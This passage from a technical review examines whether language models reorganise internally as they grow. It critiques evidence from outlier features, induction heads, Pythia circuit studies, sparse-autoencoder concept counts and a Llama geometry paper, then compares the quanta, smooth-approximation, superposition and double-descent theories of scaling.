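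The counts, however, need to be treated with caution. The 2022 team found at most seven outlier features in any model, while the rerun found hundreds or thousands. These can't all be distinct feature dimensions, since Qwen3-0.6B has only 1,024 dimensions according to its published specifications. arb8020 does not define the unit of the count. If the program counted the outliers in each text separately, the smallest model would have about 576 per text, more than half of its dimensions. A cut-off of 6 doesn't pick out exceptional dimensions in that model. The count also falls sixteen-fold between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, a far sharper change than any in the layer percentages, and arb8020 does not explain why.

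The 2022 team chose its limits so that its smallest model had exactly one outlier feature. The rerun used the same limits without retuning them. Giving the smallest Qwen3 model exactly one outlier feature would have required much stricter limits.

Averaging over so many outliers could also hide the 2022 pattern. The average can't fall below 25 per cent, because the rule excludes any outlier found in less than 25 per cent of layers. If six of the 777 outliers in Qwen3-8B reached every layer and the other 771 reached 31.8 per cent of layers on average, the overall average would be 32.3 per cent, which is the published figure. The rerun therefore shows that the typical outlier under this rule does not spread through the network as Qwen3 gets larger, but a few might.

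The mixture-of-experts results show the danger of drawing a trend from a few models. arb8020's earlier notes, which come with a warning not to treat them as rigorous research, covered three such models, with 1.3, 3.3 and 12 billion active parameters. The share of affected layers rose from 28 to 36 to 67 per cent, which suggested that the threshold had moved to a larger size. The trend did not hold across seven models. Mixtral-8x7B has slightly more active parameters than the third model but a share of only 50 per cent, and gpt-oss-120b has a lower share than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b (33 against 38 per cent).

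Some differences between these models do agree with Chen and colleagues' measurements. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which they measured a low peak, has only 110 outliers in the rerun, while gpt-oss-20b, for which they measured a high peak, has 1,465.

The code is public, so a better version would take fairly little work. It would tighten the limits until Qwen3-0.6B had a single outlier feature, keep them fixed for the larger models, and report separately which layers each dimension reaches. Running it on Pythia would add nine sizes trained on the same data, including 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which are around the supposed threshold.

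## Circuits, learned features and geometry compared across model sizes

Outlier features and massive activations involve unusually large values inside a network, but a network could reorganise what its parts do without producing such values. Researchers have looked for this kind of change in circuits (sets of components that together perform one task), in the concepts they can read from hidden states, and in the overall geometry of those states.

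### Induction heads need two layers

The best-understood circuit contains the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Klein" and, some sentences later, "Marta" again, with each name a single token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers predict "Klein":

1. In an earlier layer, one head at "Klein" attends to the token just before it. The head adds a record of that token, "Marta", to the hidden state of "Klein".
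2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for "Klein" from this enriched hidden state, so the key now reflects "Marta". The query from the second "Marta" matches it, and most of the head's attention goes to "Klein".
3. The head's output raises the score of the token it attends to, which makes "Klein" more likely to come next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occur together in the training text.

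In a standard one-layer network, step 2 fails because every head computes its keys from hidden states that describe only the token itself. The key for "Klein" therefore contains nothing about "Marta". Early work on tiny networks, which Kendiukhov reviews, found a series of such limits. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. One attention layer adds patterns with a gap, such as predicting "C" after "B" when "A" appeared earlier. With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first.

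Olsson and colleagues' largest series of models ranged from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, so even the smallest model had enough layers to form the circuit.

The need for a second layer is a real structural threshold, but parameter count is a poor way to state it. Adding a second layer to a network with hidden states of 768 numbers adds about 7 million weights. A one-layer network with hidden states of 23,600 numbers would have about 6.7 billion weights in that layer and, by the argument above, would still lack the circuit. Theoretical work suggests that one layer could perform the same task if the hidden state were exponentially larger. The threshold also depends on the standard design of attention, and it disappears in Olsson and colleagues' modified version, which mixes each token's key with the previous token's key.

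The small models changed earlier in training than the larger ones, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens instead of 2.5 to 5 billion. The timing in the larger models is known only roughly, because the team saved copies only each time the number of training steps doubled. A difference of less than a factor of two between sizes could have gone unnoticed. The team also trained each model only once.

The gain from earlier text, measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, is about 0.4 nats at every model size. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which this measure leaves out. A constant score therefore doesn't mean large and small models use context in the same way.

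The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest in small models, where researchers could remove heads one at a time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar test in a small transformer, whose loss fell suddenly when the circuit formed. After that, cutting the direct connection from first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. Those heads had contributed directly earlier in training, so the network had replaced one method with another without changing size.

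For the largest models, the evidence is mainly correlational. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random sequences also matched words across English, French and German, and one matched items by category. These examples come from a single model, so they don't show at what size heads start doing this.

### What decides when induction heads form

The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training settings of small GPT-2 models and added measurements from Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form:

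*T* = e^13.26 · *B*^0.63 · *S*^0.38

Here *B* is the number of texts the model processes before each weight adjustment, and *S* is the length of each text in tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. When the researchers added model size as a third predictor, it was the only one without a significant effect.

With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens for batches of 16 texts and about 410 million for batches of 512. Training with the larger batches takes fewer weight updates (about 780 instead of 2,800), but each update uses 32 times as much text.

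Induction heads can therefore appear at different points in training across a series of models for reasons unrelated to model size. In Meta's older series, for example, the batch size doubles between the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. By this formula, the larger batch alone would make induction heads appear after about 55 per cent more tokens in the larger model.

The formula probably doesn't transfer exactly between laboratories. Olsson and colleagues' small models read about a million tokens per training step, in texts of 8,192 tokens. For these settings the formula predicts roughly 0.4 billion tokens, below the 1 to 3 billion they reported. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues recorded the start of the rise. The largest model they trained themselves had only 350 million parameters, and they repeated only some runs with other seeds.

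Whether the heads form depends on the training text. They never formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer. The team also trained 60 copies of a two-layer, 50-million-parameter network on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. A fairly clear boundary separated the combinations that produced induction heads from those that didn't. When the same token followed only 10 per cent of the time, no heads formed, however often tokens recurred. When tokens recurred at 10 per cent of positions, a reliability of 30 per cent was enough. So a network of fixed size can have a threshold in its training data, much like the perceptron's threshold in examples per weight.

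### Circuits across the Pythia models

Studying one type of head reveals little about how a network performs a whole task, so Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for complete circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components and connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from a misleading input.

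One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit for this task, some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues found this procedure in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To test each stage, they disabled the heads they had identified and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could feed into the same stage. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and in the last stage for more than 70 per cent. The only structural difference they noted was a small one, that one type of head that detects repeated tokens was absent from the circuit in the 160-million-parameter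 model but present in the larger ones.

The timing was also similar, with name-mover heads appearing after about 2 to 8 billion tokens across the models. More parameters did not keep speeding up learning, and the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the task at about the same pace as the one with 160 million. Training every model on the same amount of text can create a false size threshold for abilities that larger models learn sooner, but it would not do so for these circuits.

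Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the number of components ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. Six model sizes are too few to show whether circuit size grows steadily or jumps. The growth may also reflect the number of heads available, which rises from 48 in the smallest of the six models to 1,024 in the largest, since a larger circuit could be the same work divided among more heads.

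The models' shapes complicate any such count. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the series, emphasises its consistent architecture, but depth and the number of heads do not rise steadily with parameter count. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and 384 heads, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and 128 heads.

Pythia-70M, the smallest model, is the clearest exception. It never learned the task with the two names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares five Pythia sizes on another simple task. Pythia-70M's accuracy was 30 to 67 per cent, while the four larger models reached at least 92.9 per cent. Its circuits also differed from theirs on several measures. These differences may just reflect its failure at the task, rather than a reorganisation between 70 and 160 million parameters, because a model that mostly fails a task has little real structure for a circuit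 search to find.

Olsson and colleagues describe another component that may appear as models grow. In their largest series, models with more than 16 layers had a few heads that found the matching earlier token but lowered its score instead of raising it. These heads first appeared between 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Copy-suppression heads behave similarly, and Tigges and colleagues found them in the circuit of a 160-million-parameter model. If the two are the same kind of head, the size at which they appeared in Olsson and colleagues' series is not a general threshold.

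The main weakness of this work is its choice of tasks. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can perform, because they needed a circuit to compare at most sizes. They therefore could not find a circuit that exists only in large models. They acknowledge that harder tasks, which models can solve in more ways, might show different trends. The results support using small models to study simple mechanisms, but they are weak evidence about abilities that small models lack.

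### A mechanism that matters more in larger models

The evidence on few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt, is less reassuring. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model answers "late". Many researchers attributed this ability to induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task (here, giving the opposite).

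To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over task prompts whose example answers were correctly matched. They then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt whose example answers were shuffled. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task. They scored every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

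The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads barely overlap, but many heads score fairly well on both tests. Removing the best induction heads therefore also removes some that help to encode the task. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy much more. This gap widened with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

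Among the results on circuits, Yin and Steinhardt's is the best evidence that a mechanism mapped in a small model can mislead researchers about a larger one. A team that studied few-shot learning only at 70 million parameters would overestimate how much induction heads contribute in larger models. But the shift is gradual across model sizes, and Yin and Steinhardt report no point at which one mechanism takes over.

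The evidence from small models is also thin, because the researchers defined the strongest heads as the top 2 per cent, which is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024 but only one in Pythia-70M. The function-vector scores do not rise steadily with size either. They are very low in Pythia-70M, which may be too small to form function-vector heads, and low in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The highest scores are in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually wide heads for their size. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width may explain part of the pattern.

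In every Pythia model, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion training tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but the reverse never happened. The abrupt appearance of induction heads therefore starts a much slower change. The timing is approximate because it comes from only eight intermediate checkpoints of each model.

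### Reading concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Circuit studies start from a task a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that breaks hidden states into components without needing a task. It multiplies a hidden state by one matrix to get a list of feature strengths, then sets all but the *k* strongest to zero. A second matrix uses the remaining strengths to build an approximation of the hidden state. Training reduces the error in this approximation, and ideally each feature comes to represent a concept that people can recognise.

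Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used this method on ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model about 26,000 exam questions and recorded the hidden state of the last token. They reported that fewer than 5 per cent of the labelled concepts were active in models with up to 160 million parameters, but about 95 per cent were active at 410 million. The jump came at the same size for most subjects, although business concepts rose more gradually and became stable only above 1 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a network needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

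This series is much better than most in the field because it has ten sizes and a shared training recipe. However, the researchers' method of reading the concepts leaves another explanation open. They trained the autoencoder only on the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. For each smaller model, they rotated its hidden states to match the largest model's as closely as possible on the same questions, then applied that autoencoder. In effect, they measured how closely each model resembles the largest one, so a small model that stored the same knowledge in a different arrangement would score badly.

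Two of their other results suggest that this can happen. When they trained autoencoders on middle layers of the 12-billion-parameter model, the features were active mainly near the layer used for training, so the same network could appear to lack a concept when read at a different depth. The cases aren't identical, because they used the rotation only between models. They also applied the final autoencoder to earlier copies of the largest model. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. The model is unlikely to have lost that many concepts and quickly relearned them, and Sawmya and colleagues mention a reorganisation of the features as one possible cause.

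The choice of *k* could also have sharpened the jump. Sawmya and colleagues kept only the strongest feature for each question, so whether a feature counted as active depended on the strength of the others. Suppose one general-purpose feature has a strength of 5.0 for every question, and the feature for the question's subject has a strength of 4.6 in one model and 5.2 in the next. A 13 per cent rise in strength would then change all the subject features from inactive to active.

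The subjects share features, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. One feature labelled "Business and Economic Dynamics" counts towards both business and economics, and "Mathematical Problem Solving" counts towards both physics and mathematics. The labels also rest on small samples, since a language model named each feature from ten texts and the researchers checked the name on ten more. Only 211 of the 512 features were ever active during the autoencoder's training. Barez and colleagues list dead features, which never activate, among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change from one training seed to another.

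Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, depth also doubles from 12 layers to 24, while the hidden state grows by only a third. The jump may still be real, but the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller model lacks the concepts or stores them differently. Training a separate autoencoder on each model, with several seeds, would be a fairer test.

Different measurements of the Pythia networks show breaks at different sizes. The circuit results change most between 70 and 160 million parameters, and the concept results between 160 and 410 million. The growth of massive activations slows at around 1 billion. None of the breaks is near 6.7 billion. Induction heads are already present in the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt examined. If the networks reorganised as a whole at some size, the breaks should coincide, so this pattern better fits separate changes in particular structures, some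 of them perhaps created by the measurements.

### Legal reasoning at 8 and 70 billion parameters

*The Geometry of Thought*, by Samuel Cyrenius Anderson, makes the boldest recent claim of reorganisation. It compares two Llama models and reports that legal reasoning "crystallises" with size. The evidence is the number of directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in hidden states, which Anderson collected from many questions in each subject. For law, this number fell from 501 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 274 in the 70-billion-parameter one, while for mathematics it was 501 in both.

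These counts show how much the models' representations of the questions vary, but they do not measure reasoning directly. Anderson took them from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The legal task was also narrow, since the models had to sort Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas.

The repeated 501 is suspicious. It appears in three of the eight combinations of subject and model, although one of the models has hidden states twice as long as the other's. A second set of figures adds to the doubt. Anderson also counted dimensions within each individual answer, and published the ratio of the first count to the second. Dividing the first count by the ratio recovers the second:

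| Subject and model | Dimensions across questions | Published ratio | Implied dimensions within an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 8 billion | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Law, 70 billion | 274 | 0.98 | 280 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Mathematics, 70 billion | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Science, 8 billion | 237 | 4.65 | 51 |
| Science, 70 billion | 235 | 1.03 | 228 |
| Code, 8 billion | 115 | 1.12 | 103 |
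| Code, 70 billion | 92 | 1.10 | 84 |

The second count is 51 in four combinations, probably because the software computed at most 500 directions across questions and 50 within an answer. Code for this count commonly adds one to the number of directions whose running total falls short of 95 per cent. It therefore returns 501 if all 500 directions together fall short, or 51 if the limit is 50. The paper mentions no such limits, so this is an inference from the numbers.

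If this reading is right, a count of 501 means "more than 500". The true count for mathematics could then have risen or fallen substantially above the limit, so its apparent stability would not be evidence that it stayed the same. The fall for law would be at least as large as reported, because removing a limit can only raise a count.

The claim that legal representations became ten times less tangled would be harder to defend. It rests on the ratio, which fell from 9.82 to 0.98. The count across questions fell by a factor of only 1.8, while the count within an answer rose by a factor of about 5.5, from 51 to 280. A value of 280 is impossible under a limit of 50, so the limit would have applied to the smaller model's legal answers but not to the larger model's. Most of the change in the ratio could then come from a change in the analysis. The paper is also inconsistent, because its discussion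 gives the smaller model's ratio as about 1.1, which would mean the ratio barely fell.

The fall from 501 to 274 still needs explaining, and a reorganisation is only one of several possibilities. One alternative is that a single direction came to dominate the variation, which can sharply lower a count of this kind. Suppose hidden states vary equally in 1,000 directions, so that 950 are needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation. If one direction grows until it accounts for 90 per cent, about half of the others are enough to supply another 5 per cent. The count drops to about 500, although the other 999 directions are unchanged. An outlier feature whose value varied strongly between questions could have this effect.

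The smaller model is also from an earlier release, Llama 3, while the larger is from Llama 3.1. According to Meta's published specifications, Llama 3 handles up to about 8,000 tokens of text and Llama 3.1 up to about 128,000. Supreme Court opinions can be long, while the questions in the other subjects are mostly short. If some opinions exceeded the smaller model's limit, the difference between releases would have affected law more than the other subjects.

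The number of questions also limits the count, which distorts comparisons between subjects. A set of *n* hidden states can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. Anderson used 164 programming problems, so the count for code could not exceed 163, whereas the legal and mathematical sets contained thousands of items. The small dataset therefore partly explains the low figures for code.

Another measure in the same paper, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring hidden states, shows little reorganisation. It stayed between about 15 and 25 for every subject at both sizes. But some differences do not depend on the suspected limits. The direction in which hidden states moved between the start and end of an answer became more consistent for law, where average alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94, and did not change for mathematics. Programming problems also separated into clearer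 groups. These may be real differences between the two models, but they don't show that size caused them.

The paper presents one result as universal. Each step from one token's hidden state to the next tended to partly reverse the step before it, with an average cosine of about −0.4 between the two (−1 would be a complete reversal and 0 no relation). Anderson interprets this as an oscillation built into transformers, but unrelated hidden states would give a similar value. Two successive steps share the middle state, which enters them with opposite signs. If the states are independent draws around a common average with variance σ², the average product of the two steps is −σ² and the average squared length of each is 2σ², so the cosine is about −0.5. A value of −0.4 may therefore mean only that neighbouring tokens have weakly related hidden states, which would be unsurprising at any model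 size.

Anderson acknowledges the limits of comparing only two sizes and proposes testing intermediate and larger models. Meta had already released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which allowed a cleaner comparison because all three sizes belong to the same release. Three sizes would still be too few to locate a threshold. Repeating the count without a limit would show whether mathematics really stays the same.

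## What theory predicts as networks grow

The breaks measured in real models occur at different sizes and are hard to separate from differences in training. A theory of what networks do with extra parameters could indicate whether to expect such breaks. Of the two main accounts of the scaling law, one assumes that a larger network acquires more skills, learning each one all at once, while the other assumes that it does the same thing as a smaller network but more precisely.

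### The quanta hypothesis

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete modules, called quanta. ("Quantization" here refers to these units, not to rounding.) A module might retrieve a fact or carry out a step of arithmetic, and a network has either learned it or not. In this model, networks learn the most useful modules first, and the frequency with which text requires each module follows a power law.

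These assumptions are enough to produce the scaling law:

1. Number the modules from the most to the least frequently used. The share of tokens that need module *k* is *p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1)) / ζ, where ζ is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1.
2. Suppose each token needs only one module, and learning that module lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount Δ. Learning module *k* then lowers the average loss by Δ*p*ₖ.
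3. A network with the first *n* modules still lacks all the later ones. Its removable loss is Δ(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …), which is approximately Δ*n*^(−α) / (αζ).
4. If every module takes up *c* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*c* modules. Substituting this for *n* gives

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + *C* · *N*^(−α)

This is the same formula as the scaling law in the first section. The smooth curve is the sum of very many small steps.

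For language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an α of 0.076 in 2020. With that value, a network with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many modules, but its removable loss falls by only 16 per cent, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. If the smaller network has 10,000 modules, the larger one has 90,000 more, and each of these removes on average less than 0.0002 per cent of the smaller network's removable loss.

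The 16 per cent figure depends on how researchers fit the curve. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no *L*∞, so all loss counted as removable. Later fits to the Chinchilla models, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022, include an irreducible part and give an α of about 0.35. With that α, a tenfold increase in size removes 55 per cent of the removable loss. But the number of new modules is the same, and each still removes less than 0.001 per cent on average.

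The hypothesis therefore predicts a very large number of sudden internal changes as networks grow, each with a tiny effect. The largest come first. With an α of 0.076, about 7 per cent of tokens depend on the most common module, while only one in 23,000 depends on the thousandth most common. If each module took up a million parameters (an invented figure), growth from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters would add about 700 modules to the existing 6,000, and the theory gives no reason to expect anything unusual in that interval.

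A module with a small effect on average loss can still be important, since a skill that matters for one token in a million could be valuable to users or dangerous. The theory also treats modules as independent, so it leaves out the case where many modules can work only once a shared module is in place. In that case, learning the shared module might set off a larger change.

### How well the hypothesis fits

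To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label naming the subtask. The network had to report whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd, and every subtask used a different set of three. They made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law with α set to 0.4, and trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer.

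The average loss fell as a smooth power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed high until the network reached a certain approximate size, then dropped. Larger networks had learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. This shows that sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve. But the researchers built the discrete subtasks and the power law into the data, so the result is not evidence that language has the same structure.

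The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They call the first group monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. On this reading, a token whose loss improves gradually relies on many modules that appear at different model sizes.

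That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small modules can reproduce any gradual curve. In the artificial task, the losses formed two clusters, one for solved subtasks and one for unsolved ones, but the losses of the Pythia models did not. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling in language is much more complicated than in their task.

They also tried to find modules directly. Two predictions that rely on the same module should push the weights in similar directions during training, so they grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, and the group sizes roughly followed a power law that matched the scaling exponent, though they describe this match as tentative.

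The first six Pythia models followed a power law with an α of 0.083. The seventh, Pythia-6.9B, did not fit the curve, and the researchers left it out of the calculation. Its misfit is weak evidence for a phase shift, even though its size is close to the supposed threshold for outlier features. It is a single model, and it was trained on no more text than models a hundred times smaller, so a shortage of training text could explain the misfit.

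The theory makes a second prediction that is easier to check. If a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of a module before learning it, similar reasoning implies that loss should fall with the amount of data *D* as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for data should therefore always be smaller than the exponent for parameters.

| Analysis | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data | Measured exponent for data |
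|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reanalysis of Hoffmann's data by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

In two of the three analyses, the exponent for data is the larger one, which the simple version of the theory rules out. More complex versions, in which modules differ in how many parameters or examples they need, might allow this result.

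### The smooth alternative

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2022) derived a power law without assuming discrete modules. They treated a network as an approximation to a single smooth function, much as flat tiles can approximate a hilly landscape. With more parameters, the network can use more and smaller tiles.

If the data vary in *d* independent ways, dividing the space they occupy into *N* tiles gives each tile a width proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). A flat tile approximates a smooth curve with an error proportional to the square of the tile's width, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error. The removable loss therefore falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). In two dimensions, four times as many tiles would reduce it sixteenfold. Loss on language falls far more slowly, and an exponent of 0.076 would correspond to a *d* of about 53.

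In this account, every prediction improves slightly with each increase in size, so nothing could arrive suddenly. It gives the same formula for overall loss as the quanta hypothesis. Neither the scaling law nor the gradual improvement on most tokens in Pythia is therefore evidence for one over the other. The minority of tokens with abrupt drops in loss fit the quanta hypothesis better, although a search through millions of tokens would probably find some steep curves by chance.

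Each account could hold for a different kind of data. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) models a dataset with percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how random links join points into clusters. Below a critical density of links, the points form many separate clusters, and above it one giant cluster dominates. Separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law behave like quanta, while a dominant cluster is a single surface that a network can approximate more and more finely. The phase transition in this model is in the structure of the data, so making the network larger while keeping the same data does not cross it.

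### When a network stores a feature

Sharp changes are well established in some simple networks. The best-known case involves superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, not a feature dimension as in earlier sections. If each feature has its own direction in the hidden state, a network with two dimensions can keep only two features fully separate. It can store more by letting their directions overlap, but then reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

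Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. Features that overlap in those dimensions interfere with each other when they are active together, which increases the reconstruction error. This interference is rare when features are sparse, meaning that they are usually zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important ones at right angles and discarded the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, the network stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

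The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why the switch is abrupt. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p* and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1. An error on the second feature counts a quarter as much as an error on the first. The network could store only the first feature, or it could store both in opposite directions, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. Leaving out an adjustable constant in the full model, the losses are:

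| Arrangement | Loss | When *p* = 0.5 | When *p* = 0.4 | When *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store only the first feature | *p*/12 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Store both in opposite directions | 5*p*²/24 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The second loss contains *p*² because storing both features causes errors only when both are active. When *p* falls below 0.4, the second arrangement becomes better, and the optimal strength for storing the second feature jumps from zero to its full value. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at this point, but its slope changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues compared candidate arrangements in this way and confirmed a first-order transition. They then trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same abrupt switches.

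Where the boundaries fall depends on the details of the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement that the original comparison left out. When both features are important and often active, a network can store them in the same direction and blur them together. For two equally important features in the example above, this works better than storing them in opposite directions whenever *p* is above about 0.57.

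Whether the change is abrupt can also depend on the model. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler network, analysed by Adam Scherlis and colleagues in 2022, in which the outcome depends on a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare large values. Below a kurtosis of 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of middling importance can get a fraction of a dimension. A feature that is active with probability *p*, taking the values +1 and −1 equally often when active and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/*p*, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than a third of the time.

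These results don't give a critical size for language models, because the switch depends on sparsity and importance, which are properties of the data. In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Features in real text vary widely in sparsity and importance, so a growing network would presumably cross the boundary for one feature at a time. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

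Later layers must also compute new features from the stored ones. Shi and colleagues review a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) about networks with a fixed number of layers of width *m*. The number of sparse features such a network could store grows exponentially with *m*. But if its design must be able to compute any chosen set of simple logical combinations of features, the number of combinations grows slightly more slowly than *m*² at best. The number of parameters in each layer also grows as *m*², so capacity for computation rises almost in proportion to parameter count, without a threshold, much as the quanta hypothesis assumes. This limit applies to whole families of tasks, and a network specialised for one task might need far fewer parameters.

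### Superposition and the scaling law

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy network in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to study how loss changes with width, and found two regimes. When superposition is weak, the network stores the most common features without overlap and ignores the rest. Its loss comes from the features it ignores, so a wider network lowers its loss by storing more of them, and the mathematics is essentially the same as in the quanta hypothesis.

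When superposition is strong, the network stores all the features in overlapping directions, and the loss comes from interference between them. For random directions in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/*m*. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 therefore halves the average from about 0.00024 to 0.00012. The wider network represents the same features with less interference, and the loss falls as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies.

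The researchers moved their toy network from one regime to the other by changing weight decay, the training setting that also affects outlier features. The share of features the network stored changed smoothly. Size alone therefore does not determine the regime, although it may contribute. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong superposition may form more easily when *m*²/2 exceeds the number of features, where *m* is the network's width. If each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary counts as a feature, this requires a width of about 316. Pythia-70M already has a width of 512, so any such condition would affect only very small language models.

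To compare the theory with real models, they examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as *m*^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted exponent of −1. They also measured overlaps in the matrix that scores the next token, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*. The second result is more relevant to phase shifts because it concerns the inside of the network, which could change abruptly even while the loss falls smoothly. They report no break in this trend, which covers models on both sides of 6.7 billion parameters.

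The test is still narrow because it measures only the matrix after the last layer, not circuits or outlier features in earlier layers. Shi and colleagues similarly object that the match doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model exactly, and it has no transformer layers. They expect its predictions to matter less above 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to add layers more than width. That would change how loss scales, but the change would come from the developers' choice of model shape.

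### Double descent

Double descent is a second well-established case, and this one involves parameter count directly. As a model grows, its error on new examples can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows the reason. Suppose the training data are 1,000 examples containing some random noise. In the standard case, with a large number of unrelated inputs, the part of the test error that comes from fitting the noise depends only on γ, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. It equals γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it, in units of the noise variance:

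| Parameters | Test error from noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 |
| 900 | 9 |
| 990 | 99 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 parameters, only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, and it usually needs extreme values to reproduce the noise. With many more parameters, countless settings fit, and the usual procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, which is much less sensitive to noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that this doesn't mean larger models always do better on new examples.

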